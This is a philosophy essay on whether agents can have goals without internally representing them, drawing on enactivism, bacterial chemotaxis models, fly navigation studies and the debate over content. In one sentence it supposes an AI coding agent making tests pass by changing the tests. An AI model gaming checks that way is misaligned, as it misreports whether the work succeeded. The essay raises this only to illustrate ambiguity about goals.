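# Can an agent have goals without representing them? Enactivism, internal representation and artificial agents

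## What the dispute is about

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that treat cognition as an agent's active engagement with its surroundings rather than the building of inner models of them. Many enactivists also hold that a living thing can pursue an outcome, and fail to reach it, even if nothing inside it stands for that outcome. Representationalists, who explain cognition and goal-directed action by internal states that stand for things, usually deny this. The dispute was originally about animals and people. It now also applies to machines, because software agents carry out long tasks on instruction and people routinely describe them as having goals.

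Four systems show how much the word "goal" has to cover. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the air around its sensor cools below that temperature, and off when the air warms above it. Its goal, if it has one, is a room at 20 degrees. If someone leaves a window open and the room stays at 15, that is a failure by the standard of whoever set the dial, but it does not harm the thermostat.

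As *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* describes, a bacterium swims towards sugar by comparing the concentration at one point with that at the next and following the rise. Its goal might be the sugar, the energy in it, or staying alive. Nobody set that goal for it, but a bacterium that swims the wrong way for long enough starves, so failure seems to be bad for the bacterium itself.

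The third system is a fruit fly holding a compass heading. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies on an air-cushioned ball and showed them a blue bar that behaved like a distant landmark. The flies would keep to one seemingly arbitrary bearing for hundreds of body lengths. The experimenters then jumped the bar by 90 degrees, as if the fly had been spun round, and looked at trials in which the fly clearly turned back to its old course. Activity in one group of neurons, the fly's compass, shifted with the apparent heading, while the pattern of activity in another group, the FC2 cells, on average stayed in place. When the experimenters used a laser to activate FC2 cells at two places in turn, the flies settled on two headings about 166 degrees apart, close to the roughly 180 degrees expected from the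 anatomy. So the fly's goal seems to be a direction, and its brain contains something that works like a setting for it. It is less obvious why straying from that direction should count as a failure, since a fly tethered on a ball doesn't get anywhere by following it.

The last example is an AI agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. When told to repair a program, it looks for the fault, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Its goal could be a working program, tests that pass or a satisfied user. If the program still crashes, the user has reason to complain, but it is much harder to say whether anything has gone wrong for the agent.

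### The terms

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is directed at and may fail to reach. The possibility of failure rules out cases like a marble in a bowl, which tends towards the bottom but does not fail when a twig stops it halfway. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on theories of agency, warns against a weaker standard, because if an observer only has to identify a preferred state to ascribe agency, the concept no longer distinguishes agents from much else.

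A norm here is a standard by which something a system does counts as success or failure. It need not be a moral or social rule. An intrinsic norm holds because of the system's own organisation. The thermostat's norm is not intrinsic because it comes from the householder.

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a fear of dogs, so it is not the same as doing something on purpose. An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses that information, according to the entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. By this definition, then, they are not internal representations.

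The content of a representation is what it describes or prescribes, and it determines when the representation is true or satisfied. A representation can be wrong, because the world may not match its content, and it can be about things that are absent or never existed. This is much of why representation appeals to people trying to explain goals, which are typically absent while an agent is pursuing them.

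Content can be descriptive or directive. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) gives everyday examples of both. A map has descriptive content. If it shows a bridge that has fallen down, the map is false and needs correcting. Furniture assembly instructions have directive content, which specifies what to bring about. If the builder leaves off a shelf, the instructions are unsatisfied rather than false, and it is the furniture that needs fixing. A representation of a goal would have to be directive. Ward notes that philosophers have mostly studied descriptive content, and it is easy to confuse the two. Evidence that an animal's brain keeps track of its surroundings is not by itself evidence that it represents a goal. In the fly, the compass cells are a candidate for descriptive representation and the FC2 cells for directive representation.

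### Why goals seem to need representing

Analytic philosophers of action have mostly started from people who do things for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard account to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Both held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, and that the reason takes the form of a short practical argument, in which one premise gives the agent's goal and the other gives the agent's view of how to reach it. Davidson added that the reason causes the action. When a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it, her desire and belief cause the movement and also make sense of it from her point of view. If she thereby alerts a burglar, she does so unintentionally. Later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, argued that intentions cannot be reduced to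 desires and beliefs, because of the part intentions play in long-term planning.

On this account, representation seems indispensable. A desire is a desire *for* something, and its content determines that light was the goal and alerting the burglar was not. But an inner state can specify an outcome and cause it without the person acting. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to be rid of the man hanging from it, and is so unnerved by this intention that his hand slips. Defenders of the account therefore have to add that the state must cause the movement in the right way. Their most persistent problem has been explaining what "the right way" is.

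Representationalists apply the main idea well beyond human reasoning. They argue that when an agent starts to act, the outcome does not exist yet and may never exist, so it cannot steer the agent. Something already present must do so, and if it steers towards one outcome rather than another, it must somehow specify that outcome. Such a state would explain how an agent can reach the same end by different routes, and also what it means for the agent to fail, namely that the world does not match what the state specifies. The state need not be conscious or verbal. Butterfill's lecture notes, Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, include an argument of this type that motor representations, the states that guide bodily movement, represent outcomes and so can link an action to the outcome it is directed at.

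The standard account is hard to apply to simple organisms. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes, which would leave bacteria and flies without any. Other philosophers ascribe representations to animals wherever that best explains their behaviour, but it can be hard to tell when it does. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which need no content, sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects more generally that it is hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency using a theory built on human intentional action.

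A defender can reply that the standard account covers only intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a reasonable reading. But if a bacterium has a goal in this basic sense, the defender has conceded that having a goal does not in itself require representing it, and the dispute is then over which goals do require representation. Opponents of representation disagree about how far their claim extends. Some claim only that certain non-human agents lack representations. Others include much of skilled human activity, such as driving or improvising jazz, and a few include all human agency, even deliberation about the future. The last position is the hardest to defend, because a long-term plan concerns things that are absent and may remain so for years.

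### The enactivist alternative

Enactivists begin with an organism that has to keep itself going. A bacterium's parts run down unless the cell keeps replacing them, so it must take in some things and avoid others. Relative to that need, what it meets is good or bad for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* gives the stock example of sucrose, which is food only because some organisms can metabolize it, and not because of its chemistry alone. Enactivists conclude that when a bacterium swims toward sucrose, the swimming has a goal, and can fail, by a standard that belongs to the bacterium. This explanation doesn't refer to any internal representation of sugar or survival.

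In *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues turned this picture into a definition of agency. They require an agent to be distinguishable from its environment, to be able to modulate its exchanges with that environment, and to have intrinsic goals by which its actions count as better or worse. The most basic of these goals is to go on existing. Much depends on whether the need to go on existing creates a norm or is only a fact about what happens to cells.

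The name "enactivism" goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch defined cognition as the bringing forth of a significant world through an organism's activity. Three main branches have grown from it, and their shared commitments are fairly modest. They all look to living systems to understand minds and treat cognition as something an embodied creature does in interaction with its surroundings.

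Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have developed the original version, which rests on autonomy. They use that word to mean the organisation of a system whose processes produce and sustain one another as a distinct whole, which has little to do with freedom from supervision. They derive sense-making from autonomy, and define it as an agent's regulation of its interactions with its surroundings according to what they mean for its own continuation. The argument about the bacterium and its sugar belongs to this version.

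Sensorimotor enactivism, developed by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, is chiefly a theory of perception. It holds that perceiving depends on practical knowledge of how stimulation changes as one moves. To feel that a sponge is soft, for example, is to be aware that it would yield if one pressed it. This theory is less relevant to goals than other branches of enactivism. It is also more compatible with representational content than its name might suggest, since Noë still allows that perceptual experience can represent how things are.

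Among enactivists, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, oppose internal representation most strongly. They hold that basic minds have no content, and that content arrives with language and social practice. But they are also wary of the autonomy-based branch of enactivism, and resist the idea that simple organisms create and consume meanings. They keep a minimal kind of intentionality, a directedness of the whole organism without conditions of truth or accuracy, and rely on natural selection to explain it. So "the enactivist view" of goals combines an argument that norms come from self-maintenance with an argument that basic minds lack content, and not all enactivists accept both.

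### Four questions, often run together

The standard account is attractive partly because it uses the agent's desire to explain four things. The desire helps to cause the movement, and its content specifies the goal. It also sets a standard of the agent's own, by which the agent has failed if the desire goes unmet. Finally, it accounts for intentionality, because a desire is about something. Without desires, these four things may have different explanations, and explaining one need not explain another.

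What produces the behaviour is a question about mechanism, which experiments can settle without any theory of content. We have an unusually good answer for the fly. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a further class of neurons, PFL3, whose activity depends on both the heading and the goal direction, and whose output helps to turn the animal left or right.

A complete account of the mechanism may still leave open which outcome is the goal. If a lamp is placed next to the thermostat's sensor, the room goes cold while the thermostat works correctly, so it is unclear whether the thermostat was regulating the room or the sensor. The AI agent's goal is unclear in the same way, because the agent might get the tests to pass by changing them. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that in flies following an odour plume, FC2 neurons signal the direction of the plume's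 edge before the fly returns to it. The recording is consistent with the goal being a direction, the plume, or the source of the smell.

The dispute is also about why a miss counts as failure for the system itself. Self-maintenance explains this naturally for the starving bacterium, but much less naturally for a fly that drifts off an arbitrary bearing. Some enactivists admit this. The enactivist paper *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* argues that failing at a cognitive purpose need not mean failing to stay alive, and that chess is governed by norms with little or no connection to survival. Representation alone does not explain why a miss counts as failure for the system either. A blueprint specifies a wall, but nothing goes wrong for the blueprint if nobody builds one. For AI systems, the standards of success still come largely from outside. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*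 (2026) reviews methods that let a system generate some of its own rewards or goals, and concludes that norms arising from an agent's own organisation have not yet been achieved.

The remaining question is what makes a system's states or activity about anything. A behaviour's usefulness to the system does not settle this. In an example of Ward's, a bacterium's flagellum moves the cell towards food on one occasion and out of danger on another, but this alone does not show that representations control it. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, proposes that intentionality belongs to whole organisms, which are directed at objects, while representation belongs to their inner states. An organism could then be directed at something without representing it, but only if that thing exists. This restriction is awkward for goals, because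 the sugar a bacterium is swimming towards exists, but its having reached the sugar does not. Varela, Thompson and Rosch described embodied action as directed "toward something that is missing".

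## How self-maintenance is supposed to create norms

Enactivists hold that a bacterium swimming the wrong way fails by its own standard. Their argument moves in several steps from a description of how cells work, which few biologists would dispute, to claims about better and worse. Several authors supplied the steps over about three decades, and one of the founders, the biologist Humberto Maturana, rejected the conclusion.

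### From self-production to sense-making

In the early 1970s Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from everything else in producing themselves. They called this autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, and these components regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. In a cell, the metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients together. The processes in a car factory produce cars rather than the factory itself, which someone else has to maintain.

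In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that a system that produces itself has a basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity. They start from Immanuel Kant, who called organisms natural purposes because their parts exist through one another and for the sake of one another. Kant thought that people cannot help judging organisms this way, but unlike Weber and Varela, he did not claim to know that organisms really have purposes. Weber and Varela also distinguish an organism's environment, the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is the same environment evaluated by how it affects the organism's continued existence.

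Later enactivists rely more on autonomy, which generalises self-production to systems that need not make their own parts. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the newer concepts as extensions of the original theory and perhaps departures from it. A system is autonomous in this sense if its processes depend on one another in a closed circle, so that each needs others in the system to keep running. The circle is closed only in its organisation, since the system still needs energy and materials from outside. Varela thought that the immune system and the nervous system were autonomous, as well as the cell.

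A cell's parts do not last without the cell, which enactivists call precariousness. Mutual dependence alone does not make a system precarious. The stones of an arch hold one another up, but a stone that falls out is still a stone. Weber and Varela found the idea of precariousness in the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an organism keeps its form only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings, and ceases to exist if the exchange stops. Unlike a rock, an organism therefore has to do something to continue existing. Jonas thought that value first arises with this need.

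So far the theory distinguishes only between surviving and not surviving. Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve falls below 10 units. One cell has 15 units and is gaining energy, and another has 15 units and is losing it. Both are still producing themselves, so by the standard of self-production they are doing equally well. The second cell falls short of the standard only when it dies, and then nothing can be bad for it because it no longer exists.

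Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity to fill this gap. Adaptivity requires both monitoring and regulation. The system must be able, at least in some circumstances, to respond differently to tendencies that take it towards the limit of survival and tendencies that take it away, and to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. The second cell in the example would be adaptive if its falling reserve caused it to swim off or switch to another fuel before the reserve reached 10. A cell that survives a shock without responding to it is not adaptive in this sense.

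Adaptivity allows these norms to come in degrees. A sick or exhausted organism is alive but worse off than a healthy one, and it responds to the difference. Sense-making is the same regulation applied to the surroundings, as when the organism approaches some things and avoids others. The theory therefore seems to need both self-maintenance, which sets the standard, and adaptivity, which makes the standard affect what the organism does. Responsiveness alone is not enough, because a system that regulates itself around an arbitrary value, as a thermostat does, has nothing of its own at stake.

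### Three conditions for agency

An adaptive cell might regulate itself only by changing its internal chemistry and never act on anything outside itself. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde therefore set out three conditions for being an agent: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

They use "individuality" to mean that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can decide to treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but nothing about those objects makes them a unit. They think robots usually count as individuals for similarly external reasons, namely that the parts move together and that a designer finds the whole useful. They also argue that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. It follows that some individuals must mark themselves off,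 but not that all agents must, since a world with self-defining observers could also contain agents whose boundaries those observers had drawn.

Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. For Barandiaran and colleagues, this means that the system as a whole modulates its exchange with its surroundings, wherever the energy comes from. Defining the asymmetry by who supplies the energy would fit a cell that pumps ions across its membrane, but it would exclude a gliding bird, which steers with small movements while the wind supplies most of the energy. Gliding surely counts as something the bird does. A statistical definition, based on whether changes in the system come before changes in its relation to the environment, is also difficult because the usual measures assume fairly steady and simple dynamics, which living systems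 often don't have.

The remaining condition is that the agent regulates this activity according to a norm. One of their test cases is the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which originates in the patient's body and moves it. Most people would hesitate to call the tremor an action, so agency must require more than an inner origin. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. A very simple protocell could meet this definition. The definition does not mention representation, and they say explicitly that it is not limited to living organisms.

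### The bacterium and its sugar

Weber and Varela use the example of sucrose, which is food only for organisms that can metabolise it. This makes "food" a relational term, but not a subjective one. Whether a given bacterium can live on sucrose is a fact about the bacterium and the sugar, and a biologist could be wrong about it.

If swimming towards sucrose succeeds because it meets the bacterium's need for energy, we would expect the swimming to depend on that need in some way, but it is not obvious that it does in *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied bacterium. The cell alternates between running in a straight line and tumbling, which points it in a more or less random direction. It keeps running while the concentration of an attractant is rising. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it can. He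 also found mutants that no longer swam towards certain substances but could still feed on them. Adler concluded that the cell responds to whatever excites its receptors, regardless of what the chemical then does for it. On this view, metabolism builds the swimming machinery but does not influence how it operates from moment to moment.

Other bacteria fit the enactivist account better. *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. If experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops being attracted to that chemical but still responds to others. There is also evidence that metabolism influences what attracts *E. coli*, including an attraction to glycerol that Adler had not found.

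Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated cells to see how much a metabolism could do without sensors (chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals). Each cell had one basic reaction, in which a catalyst combined an energy source and a building material to make more of the catalyst. The catalyst also decayed, so a cell without supplies would lose it. The metabolism affected movement only through the probability of tumbling, which rose in proportion to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed cell tumbled so often that it stayed roughly in place, while a hungry one wandered at random. Nothing in the cell detected food as such or compared one place with another.

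Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square arena. With a single patch of food, the cells gathered there. When a different food was available everywhere at a sufficient level, they mostly stayed put instead of moving to the patch, since they were already doing well enough. In another run, two corners held different kinds of food, and cells collected in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the cells from metabolising one kind. The cells drifted away from that corner and stayed in the other. When the researchers added a metabolic poison to an arena with food throughout, the cells moved away from where it was strongest.

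The remaining two experiments were about history and mixtures. In one, cells could use a patch of food only if they had another ingredient, found only in a strip on the far side of the arena. Only cells that had wandered through the strip were later attracted to the patch. In the other, two necessary resources increased along different sides of the arena, and part of the arena contained a poison. The final positions of 5,000 cells clustered where the combination let the metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

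A fixed link from sensor to motor would do badly in several of these situations. A cell with a receptor for the blocked food would have stayed in the corner with it, because the food would still have excited the receptor. A cell with no receptor for the poison would not have avoided it. Egbert and colleagues add an imaginary case of two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell driven by its metabolism would handle this without modification, whereas a cell driven by receptors would need special machinery for the combination. They did not simulate a receptor-driven cell, so they infer its behaviour from how such links work. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of the two mechanisms and found situations in which each fails to prolong survival, though a basic switch between them can combine their advantages.

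The model makes one enactivist claim about norms much more concrete. The state of the process that has to continue drives the cell's behaviour, so the cell responds to the value its surroundings have for it without first identifying what is there. The same chemical can attract the cell or leave it indifferent, depending on what the cell can currently do with it.

But the model does not fully illustrate the theory. The modellers supplied the membrane and the motor, which a real cell has to make, and moving uses no energy. They also chose the chemical constants by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they wanted to study. It is doubtful whether the cells are adaptive in Di Paolo's strict sense, because tumbling depends on the amount of catalyst and not on whether that amount is rising or falling. Egbert and colleagues also report that the self-amplifying reaction was not strictly necessary,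 and that a simpler one would have produced much of the same behaviour. If so, two simulated cells could move in much the same way although only one maintained itself. An enactivist would attribute norms only to that one, and would have to do so on grounds other than its behaviour.

### Habits, and behaviour that ignores survival

Much of what animals do has little to do with staying alive, such as the fly's holding an arbitrary bearing. Some of it is harmful, such as smoking or refusing food on a hunger strike. If metabolism were the only source of norms, giving in after a day would count as success for a hunger striker.

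Enactivists have responded by looking for other things that sustain themselves. Weber and Varela already thought that an animal owes its autonomy to the organisation of its nervous system, and is not just a larger version of a self-producing cell. Barandiaran and Rama develop the idea for behaviour in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. Their simplest case is a single habit. Each time someone performs a habit, the brain connections and muscle patterns that support it become stronger, and often the surroundings change to suit it, which makes the next performance more likely. A habit is also precarious in its way, since it tends to fade without practice.

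A single habit gives only a weak kind of norm. Lighting another cigarette helps preserve a smoking habit, but few people would therefore call it a success for the smoker. Barandiaran and Rama compare an isolated habit to a parasite, and think that proper norms appear only with a web of interdependent habits. A musician's practising, posture, listening and early nights might form a small web like this. Staying out late is then bad relative to the whole, because it undermines the practising, which supports much of the rest. Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors within such a web. An action can also fail more locally, by not providing what other actions need from it, as when a hand misses a cup and drinking cannot follow.

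This deals reasonably well with the hunger striker. For someone whose life is organised around a political commitment, eating could be the failure, even though it would be good for the body. It is less clear what to say when the two standards conflict and nothing ranks them. An addiction can come to organise a person's friendships, money and daily routine, so that recovery disrupts habits that a relapse would preserve. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the addict's body and remaining habits supply norms against the drug, but they would still need a reason to give those norms priority. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* raises chess as a problem for tying cognitive norms to survival. Replacing survival with the persistence of habits doesn't obviously help, since a player who enjoys chess can lose every game for years and keep playing. The losing moves seem to be bad because of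 the rules and the aim of the game.

Reproduction poses a different problem. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and it is hard to see which self-maintaining organisation benefits. The main rival account, on which norms come from natural selection, can explain this case. It says that a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to favour the trait in the past, so the salmon's journey succeeds if it produces young. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau built theories of mental content on this basis. The account also explains error easily, because a mechanism can fail to do what its ancestors did. But it makes an organism's norms depend on its history, so the first protocell, which had no selected ancestors, would have had no norms even while it was maintaining itself. Barandiaran and Rama prefer self-maintenance partly because it bases norms on how the organism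 is organised now. The salmon is a good reason to accept both sources of norms, but then self-maintenance is not the root of all biological norms.

### Flames and storms

A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air as hot gas rises. A hurricane's winds speed up the evaporation of warm seawater, which helps to power the winds. Both keep themselves going and would soon disappear if the process stopped. If self-maintenance creates norms, a draught seems to be bad for the flame and cold water bad for the hurricane, which most people would take as a reason to doubt the theory.

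Barandiaran and Rama reply that whirlpools and similar structures are much simpler than organisms, which produce their own constituents and actively separate themselves from their environment. They acknowledge that this contrast is debated. It is also unclear why the contrast should matter to norms, especially since they allow that habits, which have no membrane, can ground norms too.

Adaptivity offers a better answer. As the wax runs out, the flame shrinks and dies, but it never responds to being close to dying. A grass fire is a harder case because it survives by moving from burnt ground to fresh fuel. Even so, it spreads wherever heat meets dry grass, whether it is raging or almost out. The simulated bacterium does change its behaviour when its metabolism runs low. This difference is real but small in so simple a system, and an enactivist who relies on it alone must accept that some chemical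 systems have norms while very similar ones lack them.

### Whose purposes are they?

Maturana accepted that living systems maintain themselves but denied that this gives them purposes. In their early work, he and Varela described living systems as machines without purposes, and treated purpose as something that observers add when they describe what such systems do. Kee (2018) explains in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism* that Maturana counted every living system as a cognitive system, with or without neurons, because it acts in ways that are relevant to its own maintenance. But Maturana did not think that this relevance amounted to an aim. In his view, a cell does whatever its structure and surroundings make it do at each moment, and some cells last longer than others as a result.

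Varela later changed his mind, and his paper with Weber defends the change with an argument from Jonas. On this argument, people know from their own experience what it is to want to go on living and, as living bodies, can recognise the same striving in other organisms, even a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, who have defended Maturana's position against the enactivists, object that this is anthropomorphism. The objection seems right about bacteria, since the experience of wanting to live is evidence about creatures that have experiences, and it is doubtful that bacteria do. Kee, who is much friendlier to arguments from experience, similarly complains that Jonas applied terms like "subjectivity" and "freedom" to cells and to people as if they meant the same in both cases. Kee would reserve the experiential notion of sense-making for sentient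 animals.

An enactivist can give up the argument from experience and keep the one from organisation. Barandiaran and Rama say that a heart is supposed to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its doing so, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn. This argument requires neither experience nor an observer, because the dependence would exist even if nobody had ever studied hearts. A follower of Maturana can accept all of this and still ask what "supposed to" adds to "depends on". Barrett similarly asks whether enactivists in general have restored genuine purposes to biology or only found a "more sophisticated way of explaining" the appearance of purpose.

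The most defensible answer is that the argument adds only a reason to choose one standard over the many others an observer could apply. An observer could judge a bacterium by how well it makes yoghurt, but the bacterium would not cease to exist if it made bad yoghurt. It would cease to exist if it stopped feeding, whether or not anyone took an interest in it. This is enough for a norm that is intrinsic in the sense used here, which the thermostat lacks, but it does not establish that the bacterium cares about anything.

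### Survival and correctness

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, reject even the modest version. Like the enactivists, they oppose internal representations, but they follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in arguing that norms cannot be grounded in facts at all. In their view, someone who says that a bacterium is searching for sugar is interpreting its behaviour, not describing a further fact about it.

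Their more specific argument uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is learning to add. The pupil has correctly added 2 to many numbers below 1,000. Asked for 1,000 plus 2, he answers 1,004, and explains that he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". His interpretation fits every example he has seen. If following a rule meant acting on one's own interpretation of it, he would be right, but so would anyone who gave any other answer, and there would be no point in speaking of right and wrong. Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that sense-making has the same defect. If sugar means whatever the bacterium's response makes it mean, the bacterium cannot get it wrong. A real norm requires a difference between what seems right and what is right, and the agent has to be able to discover that it has made a mistake. They think that agents acquire this ability through training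 in social practices. Once trained, someone can follow a rule alone, as Robinson Crusoe might in naming the trees on his island.

Adler's experiments suggest a reply to part of this. An *E. coli* cell that swims towards a chemical it cannot metabolise is responding in its usual way, but the response does nothing to feed it. The standard therefore depends on what keeps the bacterium going, which can differ from what it usually does. Heras-Escribano and colleagues have a stronger case about discovering mistakes. An adaptive cell may change what it is doing as its reserves fall, but that falls well short of realising that it was wrong. If a norm has to be a rule that an agent can knowingly follow or break, bacteria have none. It is much less obvious that norms in the weaker sense, as standards of success and failure, require a community, since a heart can fail without anyone having taught it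 to pump.

Even if the reply works, it establishes a standard only for what the bacterium does. A cell that follows a useless chemical has failed to feed itself, but facts about self-maintenance don't determine whether it also mistook the chemical for sugar.

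## The enactivist case against internal representation

A bacterium can mistake a useless chemical for sugar only if some state inside it is about sugar. Enactivists who reject internal representation think that the cell has no such state and swims well without one. They have four main arguments for extending this view to animals and to much of what people do. One of these, Hutto and Myin's argument about content, rules out representation in every creature without language if it works, while some of the others are better read as claims about particular tasks or theories of the mind.

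### Perception, thought and action

In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), the philosopher Susan Hurley compared the standard view of the mind to a sandwich. Perception is one slice and brings information in, action is the other slice and carries out decisions, and thinking is the filling. On this view, an animal first works out what is there and only then decides what to do, so it needs a representation, some inner record of the scene, to decide with.

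Enactivists use Hurley's criticism as an argument against representation. They say that representing the world requires perception to finish before action begins, but that perceiving partly consists of moving. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* gives examples from touch and hearing. The vibrations produced by a fine texture depend on the speed and direction of the hand moving across it, and turning the head helps to locate a sound by changing its timing and loudness at each ear. If perceiving already involves acting, no representation is needed to connect the two.

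This assumes that a representation must be a neutral record for some later process to consult. Andy Clark and others have described action-oriented representations, which are partial and geared to what the animal is doing. Ruth Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there, without their having to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it. On Millikan's view, separate beliefs and desires are a more sophisticated development.

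Predictive theories of the brain close the gap differently, by holding that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and reduces the error, either by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the input changes to fit. Clark has defended such a theory, and Gonçalves (2025) notes in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad* that it relies heavily on representation. It does so because a prediction has to represent the input the brain expects.

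The objection works against the sandwich model, but a representationalist can give up that model. Nervous systems also may not always mix description with direction. In the fruit fly, separate groups of cells seem to do the two jobs.

### A ready-made world

Varela, Thompson and Rosch also objected that representationalists take for granted a world with a fixed set of features, which the mind's job is to recover. Their main counterexample was colour. Pigeons have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, so there seems to be no single set of colours that both species ought to recover.

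A related problem is relevance. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and a perfect copy of a scene would include all these resemblances without indicating which to act on. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, an agent's needs and goals determine which ones are relevant. Enactivists conclude that representationalists have not explained how anything comes to matter to an agent.

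But a representation doesn't have to be a copy. A map of a city's step-free entrances leaves out almost everything about the city, and what it includes depends on the needs of people who use wheelchairs. It is still a representation, and it is wrong if an entrance it marks has a step. An animal's brain could similarly represent things as edible or dangerous for that animal, and sometimes be wrong about them.

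This reply explains how representations can be selective, but not why anything matters to the agent. The map is useful because of what its users need, and adding detail to it would not explain why they need it. Selectivity causes trouble for enactivists too, as one of their early models illustrates. Bittorio, in *The Embodied Mind*, is a simulated ring of cells, each in state 0 or 1, surrounded by random 0s and 1s that sometimes overwrite a cell. Under one updating rule, an odd number of disturbances at the same place changes the ring's pattern, and an even number leaves it as it was. Varela, Thompson and Rosch described the ring as bringing forth a domain of significance, though, as Kee notes, they admitted that this was a long way from interpretation that depends on experience. The ring is selective, but it has nothing to lose by missing an odd number of disturbances, so it is hard to see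 why they should be significant for it.

Enactivists hold that an organism has its own continued existence to lose. A representationalist can accept this and use self-maintenance to explain why sugar matters to an animal, and representation to explain how the animal keeps track of it. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that representing a goal is not enough for having one, but it does not show that an agent can have a goal without representing it.

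### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's argument, from *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), begins with the sense in which tree rings carry information about a tree's age. One state of affairs carries such information about another if the two vary together lawfully or reliably enough. Hutto and Myin call this covariance. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An internal representation has content, so there are conditions under which it is true, accurate or satisfied.
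2. The only information that natural science can find in basic minds, without already assuming content, is covariance.
3. Covariance does not supply conditions of truth, accuracy or satisfaction.
4. No available theory explains, in scientifically respectable terms, how a creature without language could get from covariance to content.
5. There is therefore no good reason to think that basic minds contain representations.

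The third premise is the most secure. Suppose sugar and a useless chemical excite the same receptor in a bacterium. The receptor's activity then covaries with the presence of either chemical. This covariation doesn't make the response to the useless chemical an error, because the activity indicates "sugar or the useless chemical" as reliably as it would indicate sugar if only sugar excited the receptor.

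Most replies therefore attack the fourth premise, usually by appealing to function. On the selection-based theories of Millikan, Neander and Papineau, the receptor's response to the useless chemical is a false alarm if selection favoured the receptor for leading the cell's ancestors to sugar. Hutto and Myin accept the biology but think it yields only directedness without content, since something can fail to perform its function without being false, as when a heart fails to pump. They also argue that selection is too coarse to fix content. If the cell's ancestors met sugar only as molecules of a certain shape, their success does not determine whether the receptor represents sugar, that shape or a source of energy.

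The comparison with the heart seems to miss that a receptor's signal has its own standard, separate from the standard for the swimming. The signal can fail to match the world even though the behaviour succeeds, as when a cell follows the useless chemical and happens to run into sugar. It can also match the world while the behaviour fails because something blocks the way. This separate standard is at least part of what people mean by accuracy, and the heart has no equivalent. Functional theories can therefore probably explain a thin kind of correctness, though the problem of determining exactly what the signal is about remains. Whether to call this content may be partly a verbal question. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, suspects the same of several disputes between Hutto and Myin and their opponents.

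Language creates a further difficulty, because Hutto and Myin accept that people who speak have thoughts that are true or false. Marcin Miłkowski objects that if the hard problem rules out content in animals, it should rule it out in speakers too, and then nothing anyone says would be true, including the argument itself. Hutto and Myin answer that content arises when a community enforces norms for using public symbols, but their account is only a sketch. Even if they are right about where content begins, Raleigh sees no reason why scientists could not then ascribe it to parts of the brain. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a pocket calculator, whose numerals may mean something only because people use them to count. Saying that one component carries the one still helps explain how the calculator works.

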